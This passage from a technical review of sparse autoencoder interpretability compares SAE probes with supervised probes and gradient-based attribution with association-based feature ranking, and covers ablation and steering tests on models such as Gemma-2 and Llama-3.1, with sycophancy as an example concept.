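If a concept needs several features, a researcher might as well train a supervised probe on the model's activity without an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They used activity from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

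For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features with the largest absolute mean difference on the training data and fitted a logistic regression. The ordinary methods were logistic regression on the raw activity and four alternatives, including a small neural network. To avoid favouring either side, they chose the best method for each task on validation data and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score.

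With plenty of balanced data, validation chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which a small set of meaningful features might be expected to help:

- They reduced the training data to between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- They varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
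- They tested on altered data for eight tasks, for example after translation.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them. In one failure on altered data, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Testing only on English text could not have revealed that the feature covers the concept in only some languages.

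The result depends partly on pooling, or how the probes combine tokens. SAE probes on the last token beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the text raised this to 19.6%. But when Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Better feature selection could probably improve the SAE probes, since ranking features individually by mean difference can fill the 16 places with near-duplicates. However, an SAE computes its features from the model's activity, so they cannot contain information that the activity lacks. An SAE can only make the information in the activity easier for a probe to learn from, and there was little sign of this in these experiments.

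### Choosing k, and combining features to steer

Baker's method, ESSI, starts from a ranked list and needs a rule for where to stop. It keeps the smallest number of features whose classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy of a classifier on the whole dictionary:

$$k^* = \min\{k \le 64 : \text{acc}(\text{top } k) \ge 0.95\,\text{acc}(\text{all})\}$$

If no $k$ up to 64 is enough, Baker uses 64. A binary search finds $k^*$ in a few steps by testing the middle of the range and discarding half of it each time. This assumes that accuracy never falls as $k$ grows, which may not hold on a small held-out set, so Baker records every value tested.

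The rule may stop too early when the concept is rare. If an object covers 10% of the image patches, a classifier that always predicts "absent" is 90% accurate. If the whole dictionary reaches 94%, the target is 89.3%, which a classifier using a single uninformative feature could reach. Balancing the two classes or replacing accuracy with F1 would avoid this. ESSI also ranks features individually, so several of those it keeps may be redundant.

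MAXBENCH steers with several features at once. Appapogu and colleagues use the decoder directions of up to 16 top-ranked features as the columns of a matrix $L$. They draw random coefficients $\mathbf{z}$ from a normal distribution centred on zero and move the model's activity $\mathbf{h}$ towards the resulting point:

$$\mathbf{h}' = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h} + \alpha L\mathbf{z}$$

For the concept of animals, different samples should make the model write about different species. The best alternatives to SAE features in the comparison worked similarly but centred the samples on the average activity for the concept, which accounted for much of their advantage.

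The SAE version uses random coefficients centred on zero, so half of them are negative even though SAE activations never are. With 16 features, only one sample in 65,536 has no negative coefficient, and nearly every sample subtracts some of the directions it is meant to combine. This puts the SAE version at a disadvantage that has little to do with the quality of the features, so the comparison is a weak test of whether they cover the concept.

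### When the true features are known

In a language model, nobody can check whether the top-ranked feature corresponds to something the model represents. *SynthSAEBench* makes this check possible with synthetic activation vectors built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Many of these features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only when the more general one does. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model represents.

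This limits how often a search can succeed. At most a quarter of the true features can have their own SAE feature, so for a true feature chosen at random, the top-ranked SAE feature will be a poor match or a mixture at least three-quarters of the time. A good match is more likely for common features, which SAEs tend to learn first.

Even the features an SAE does learn are imperfect. The benchmark pairs each SAE feature with the true feature whose direction is most similar and calculates F1 by comparing when the two fire. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88, while logistic regression on the same activity averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common true features. The artificial data follow the superposition hypothesis exactly, so the gap comes from the SAEs and not from a failure of that hypothesis.

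SAE features can be impure even when probing accuracy is high. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark and tested how well 16 features together could detect a single true feature. Accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average cosine similarity between SAE features and their true counterparts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At a similarity of 0.79, about 38% of an SAE feature's squared length lies outside the direction of the matching true feature. A classifier can cancel out these impurities by combining features, but they remain when a researcher interprets the features one at a time.

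Chanin also built concepts from several true features, since "the letter L" may mean "capital L or lowercase l". For these concepts, probing scores correlated better with SAE quality when the probe used 16 features instead of one. When the SAE could be expected to have learned all the parts, the rank correlation with average cosine similarity was 0.48 with one feature and 0.87 with 16.

### Known and unknown concepts

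Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results on SAEs come from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect it or steer with it, which many other methods can also do. They cite a comparison on 500 concepts in which four alternatives, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than SAEs. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher wants to discover which concepts matter, as in "which properties of a headline predict clicks?" An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts without the labels that a supervised probe would need for each one.

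Kantamneni and colleagues' results both support and weaken this argument. One SAE feature separated AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. Another feature led them to suspect wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They later reached the same conclusions with ordinary probes, for example by running one over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it responded most. SAEs were therefore not necessary for these discoveries, although they were used first and showed several possible explanations at once.

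Splitting and absorption affect discovery too. A general property may be missing from the list if it is split among narrower features, and a description such as "starts with S" omits the exceptions. Discovery also considers more candidates than testing a named concept does, so chance matches are a greater risk. HypotheSAEs, which Movva and Peng helped to develop, addresses this by testing its descriptions on held-out texts. Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that results on known concepts are improving and that SAEs may be competitive where cost matters.

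Ranking features against a labelled concept falls between the two kinds of task, because the concept is known but the features that carry it are not. A supervised probe on the raw activity is the better starting point for someone who has labels and only wants to detect sycophancy. It takes little compute to train, and splitting and absorption do not affect it. It still needs held-out data, since a linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels perfectly. Like a feature, it can also rely on correlates of the concept. The SAE search is more useful for finding out what sycophancy consists of in the model, such as whether praise and giving in to false claims have separate features. A probe trained on the same split then provides a benchmark for how much of the concept those features miss.

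## Whether a high rank predicts an effect on the model

A high rank for sycophancy is evidence that a feature indicates sycophancy, but it does not show that changing the feature would change how sycophantic the model is. For example, a feature might fire on praise the model has already written and have no influence on what it writes next.

Some uses need only the first claim:

- Flagging sycophantic replies, sorting survey answers or marking binding sites in proteins requires a feature that indicates the concept. It does not matter whether the model uses the feature.
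- Making a model less sycophantic by steering or ablation requires a feature that affects its behaviour.
- Explaining a reply by saying that the model flattered the user because a sycophancy feature was active requires both.

Ranking statistics compare activations with labels, so they test only whether a feature indicates the concept.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

Guo and colleagues define a quantity for the second claim, which they call intervention attribution. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's activity at every token position after the first, and $F(\mathbf{x})$ an output such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ to the activity. In steering, the edit is a fixed multiple of the feature's direction. In ablation, it subtracts the feature's contribution at each position, so it differs from prompt to prompt. The attribution is

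$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\mathbf{x})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(\mathbf{x})$ lists how fast the output changes as each number in the activity increases. One backward pass through the model, which training also uses, computes the gradient for a prompt. If the output rises by 0.2 per unit along a feature's direction and an edit subtracts three units, the predicted change is −0.6. The attribution is the average of these predictions over prompts.

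The researcher first has to choose which output to measure. For a factual question this is easy, because there is one correct answer. For sycophancy, the output could be the difference in log-probability between a reply that accepts the user's mistake and one that corrects it.

### Why data on associations cannot determine the effect

Suppose a model's activity has only two coordinates. One prompt has the activity $(0,0)$ and an output of 0, and another has $(1,0)$ and an output of 1. Every function of the form

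$$F(\mathbf{x}) = x_1 + t\,x_2$$

fits these observations exactly, whatever the value of $t$, because $x_2$ is zero on both prompts. Any correlation, mean difference or regression slope is also the same for every $t$. But steering by one unit along the second coordinate changes the output by $t$, which could be large, zero or negative. More prompts on the same line would not help.

Guo and colleagues prove the general version in the same way. The differences between the prompts' activity vectors span some set of directions. Adding to $F$ a linear function that varies only outside those directions leaves every observation unchanged. If the average edit lies even partly outside them, the added function can shift the edit's effect by any amount, so the observations determine neither the size nor the sign of that effect.

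This condition held in their data. They compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most 11, so the differences within a group spanned at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside that span. In principle, one could estimate the whole function, and hence its gradient, from enough prompts that varied in every direction. Ranking features one at a time does not do this, and anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient directly.

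### Three reasons the predictions differ

A ranking statistic does not say how much an edit should change the output. To get such a prediction from associations, Guo and colleagues fit a linear regression of the output on the activity along a feature's direction at the last token. They multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes there. The difference between this prediction, $\rho$, and the attribution has exactly three parts:

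$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activity, so that the slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. The omitted-variable term appears when the feature rises together with something else that affects the output. Splitting and absorption can cause this, because they spread a concept over features that depend on one another. The covariance arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the output is most sensitive. It is zero for steering, which applies the same edit to every prompt.

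Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column here adds the exact average effect of the edit.

| Source of the difference | Activity | Output | Edit | Prediction from association | Attribution | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $x_1$ and $x_2$ always equal | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
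| Covariance | $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the covariance example, the prediction from association is exactly right, but the attribution is twice the actual effect. The attribution extrapolates from the output's initial rate of change, but here the output flattens as $x$ approaches zero. The attribution is therefore also an approximation, and researchers need to check it against real interventions.

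### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues ran those checks on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each. They used eleven tasks, including naming a country's capital and subtracting two-digit numbers, and chose candidate features with FDFI, a measure of importance that accounts for dependence between features.

For steering, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% of the regression slope. Sampling noise explains only part of this gap, because if the two quantities had been equal, noise in the slopes would have produced a typical ratio of 7% to 23%.

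In a separate test, they steered the model by small amounts on 380 feature-task pairs, chosen for their large slopes. In all 380 cases, the attribution had the right sign and was closer to the measured effect than the slope was. This is weak support, because a gradient is by definition the effect per unit of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

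Ablation is a better test because the size of the change it makes depends on how strongly the feature fires. The table compares predictions with the measured effects of ablating one feature at a time. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, association | Average error, gradient | Average error, association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
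| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

Sign accuracy of 17% to 35% looks worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. It is this low mainly because the comparison counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The regression uses only the last token, so it predicts zero change whenever the feature is inactive there.

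Guo and colleagues also fitted regressions to averages over all prompt positions, which nearly eliminated the zero predictions. These regressions still predicted changes several times larger than the attribution, and their sign differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Fitting to averages therefore removed much of the apparent failure, but the sign of the predicted change remained unreliable on three of the four models.

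### Choosing features by rank or by gradient

A statistic could predict effects badly and still rank features in a useful order. To test this, Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features per task in six ways, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. One method maximised the total attribution on training prompts. The other five used FDFI, a rank test, correlation, the regression slope, or the difference in mean activation between prompts with high and low outputs. The average effects below are calculated from their reported results for 28 combinations of model and task.

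| Rule | Average effect of ablating the set | Combinations in which the attribution set had a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.07 | – |
| FDFI | 0.58 | 23 of 28 |
| Mean difference | 0.35 | 24 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Regression slope | 0.01 | 28 of 28 |

The attribution rule's lead is unsurprising, because it chose features for the size of their effect. The small effects of the sets chosen by correlation are more informative, because correlation was the best statistic in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests of explanations but did worse than mean difference here. Mean difference probably did better because it favours features with large activations, and ablating those changes the model's activity more. The comparison did not include random sets, so it cannot show how much correlation improves on chance.

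The lead over FDFI is uncertain. The confidence interval for the lead included zero when it accounted for the choice of tasks, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average. The researchers also designed this comparison after seeing their main results.

A top-ranked feature can have less effect on the model than a lower-ranked one. For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first for this task raises the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd of 39 raises it to 0.403, although this edit is a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

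Guo and colleagues warn that they chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required the attribution set to have a larger effect than the FDFI set. Only this case qualified, so it cannot show how common such differences are. The same two features had smaller effects on two other prompts. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy, while ablating the top-ranked feature changed either value by at most 0.001.

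High-ranked features can still be useful for steering, especially in large sets. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared four rankings based on activations. On Llama-2-7B, steering with the top features raised the success rate for changing sentiment from 38% to between 45% and 66%, depending on the ranking.

The exact order mattered less. On Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. The order is therefore imperfect, but it may still be informative. If the order within ranks 51 to 150 were meaningless, about half of the sets should have beaten the original.

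Liu and colleagues attribute the imperfect order partly to feature splitting, which can give related features very different scores. Their method takes the highest-ranked features and, from a wider pool, adds the features with the most similar directions. It improved the success rate in all 24 comparisons of model, task and ranking, typically by about one percentage point and at most by 4.5.

### Ablating strongly enriched features

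*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests whether features that rank high for a concept also have an effect specific to it. The concept is a particular next token. The paper ranks features by enrichment, the ratio described earlier, and a feature passes if its enrichment exceeds 4.

The enrichment test rejected all 16 null features, four for each model layer:

- a random direction
- the direction of a strongly enriched feature with its coordinates shuffled
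- the same direction with noise added
- a feature that almost never fires

None of the null features scored above 1.2. The paper concedes that this "tests little", because adding noise cut the original features' enrichment from 137–187 to about 1. A harder test would include null features with scores near the threshold.

The ablation test subtracts a feature's contribution and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. If $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction loss where the next token is the concept, and $\Delta L_{\text{other}}$ the increase elsewhere, the test statistic is

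$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{other}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

Ablation supports a feature if $S$ exceeds 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. Comparing with other positions matters because removing any active feature may worsen predictions in general. Each feature also had up to three control features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had a different top token.

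Ablation supported 45% of the 405 features that had enough test data and a suitable control, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 29 to 58 percentage points. Both groups were equally active, so activity cannot explain the difference, and enrichment must help predict a feature's effect. Among the features that passed, those with higher enrichment were also somewhat more likely to be supported. Ablation supported 55% of the ten most enriched features per layer and 45% of all 150.

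Yet more than half of the strongly enriched features failed the test. Either they had no specific effect or ablation did not reveal it. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers used the gradient of the model's score for the token to compute directions that should affect it, then ablated them. The test detected 90% of these directions in the two layers of Pythia-160M, where 40% of the enriched features passed. In Pythia-410M, ablating these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

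A second intervention added each feature where it was normally inactive. This supported 65% of the features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. Neither intervention supported 30% of the features. The 65% is harder to interpret because the second intervention had no matched controls.

After a first run, the researchers changed parts of the experiment, including the definition of the concept and the method of ablation. The first run had given a similar result, 46% against 7%. But the figures may not carry over to a concept such as sycophancy, because a feature that fires just before a particular token is already close to the model's output, while a feature that responds to a whole reply may be further from it.

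### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect the text it writes. They measure both with the logit lens, which converts a direction in the model's activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For each feature, they take the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

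The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are among these 20. The output score comes from amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take whichever of the 20 tokens the model then ranks highest and compute

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right) \times \text{probability}$$

The output score is the increase in this value over the unedited model.

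Input and output scores were calculated for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, and few features scored high on both.

One feature from layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it has no clear effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature from layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produces a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

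The choice of layer therefore matters when ranking features. In an early layer, the feature that best matches a word may do little to make the model write it. A good steering feature in a late layer may rank low if the labels mark where the word occurs, because the feature fires before the word rather than on it.

Arad and colleagues then steered with each feature and counted how many of its 20 tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular because the same 20 tokens define the output score and measure success.

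Their results on AxBench avoid that problem. In this benchmark, a language model rates steered replies from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and following the user's instruction. The best-filtered features scored as follows on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, unfiltered, in Arad and colleagues' run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
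| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the scores AxBench reported. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the filtered ones scored 86% higher in layer 20 and 21% higher in layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out the features that failed the filter, so it does not show how well SAEs steer towards an arbitrary concept. Even after filtering, asking the model for the concept worked about twice as well as steering with SAE features.

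### Whether interpretable features steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions of features predicted the features' activations on other texts, and measured steering with AxBench's ratings.

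Kendall's $\tau$ between the SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so in a randomly chosen pair, the more interpretable SAE steers better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest when about 50 features fired on each token ($\tau$ = 0.54) and absent in the least sparse SAEs.

These comparisons are between whole SAEs, with scores averaged over many features, so they do not show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE steers better. The interpretability scores also measure how well a description predicts a feature's activations, not how highly the feature ranks for a labelled concept.

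Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the three models' average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. Selecting by output score gave 0.23–0.29. Their method needs no labels, so it measures whether a feature affects the model at all, not whether it affects a particular concept.

They report that interpretability no longer predicts usefulness after this selection. But the value they give, $\tau$ = −0.07, compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. SAEs that steer badly at first have more room for a large percentage improvement, and more interpretable SAEs started with somewhat better scores. The near-zero value therefore does not show that interpretability stops mattering among the selected features.

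### Effects depend on strength

A steering result at one strength may not hold at others. In Arad and colleagues' example, steering with the "hair" feature had no effect at a low strength, produced fluent text at a moderate one and made the model repeat "hair" at a high one. A test at only the low or the high strength would have missed that the feature can be useful for steering.

Gradient predictions also become less reliable as the edit grows. Guo and colleagues steered with their FDFI candidates at one and five times each feature's maximum activation. At the lower strength, the attribution had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of candidates. At the higher strength, the attribution differed from the measured effect by more than half the attribution's size for 65% to 74% of candidates.

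The best feature to steer can also change with steering strength. At a strength of one maximum activation, the candidate with the largest attribution also had the largest effect per unit of steering in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task. At five times that strength, this was true in 5 of the 28, compared with about 3 expected from random choice. FDFI's ranking was no better than random at either strength. Researchers therefore need to test features at the strength they intend to use.

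### When ablation has no effect

A feature can contribute to a behaviour even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose two features, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, both promote sycophancy, and the output is

$$F = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2)$$

If both activations are 1, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient is also zero, so the attribution misses both features. A concept split over several features could plausibly behave this way. Ablation also leaves in place any model activity that the SAE did not reconstruct, which may carry the same information.

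*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports 100 features that had an effect when added but not when removed, which fits this explanation. However, the experiment did not test for redundancy, and adding activation may have been a stronger intervention than removing it. Ablating similar features together would be a more direct test.

### An effect does not confirm the label

If adding a feature makes replies more sycophantic, the feature may represent flattery. But it could also represent enthusiasm or agreement, or just make the model use exclamation marks that raters associate with flattery. Changing one word can change everything the model writes after it, as with the "wait" feature and longer reasoning.

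An effect on the model can imply little about meaning. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, gradient directions passed the ablation test 90% of the time in Pythia-160M, but the researchers had computed them to affect a token rather than taking them from the features the SAE had learned.

It helps to measure unrelated behaviours as well as the intended one, and to compare the feature with others that are similarly active. If adding a feature labelled "sycophancy" also makes the model write more enthusiastically about recipes, the label is probably too narrow. The earlier tests of what the feature responds to, with the concept's correlates held constant, are still necessary.

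### Choosing the best steering feature

Trying many features and keeping the one that steers best is another search, and it inflates the chosen feature's score in the same way. Suppose a behaviour appears in 30% of replies, and a researcher steers with 200 features that have no effect on it. With 50 replies per feature, the best feature will typically appear to raise the rate to 48%. Trying six strengths for each feature could raise this to 52%.

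Wang and colleagues chose each steering strength on five instructions and scored it on five others, so choosing the strength did not inflate the score. But they also tested several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best one, which may have inflated the improvement they reported. CLiF's best steering result may be inflated for the same reason. MoRFI avoids this risk by testing on fresh questions.

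A researcher who wants to steer a model can use the labels to shortlist features, then compare them at different strengths on a second set of prompts. The researcher then needs to test the chosen feature and strength once on a third set, alongside features that are similarly active but ranked low for the concept. If the low-ranked features change the behaviour just as much, the ranking has not helped to find a better feature for steering.
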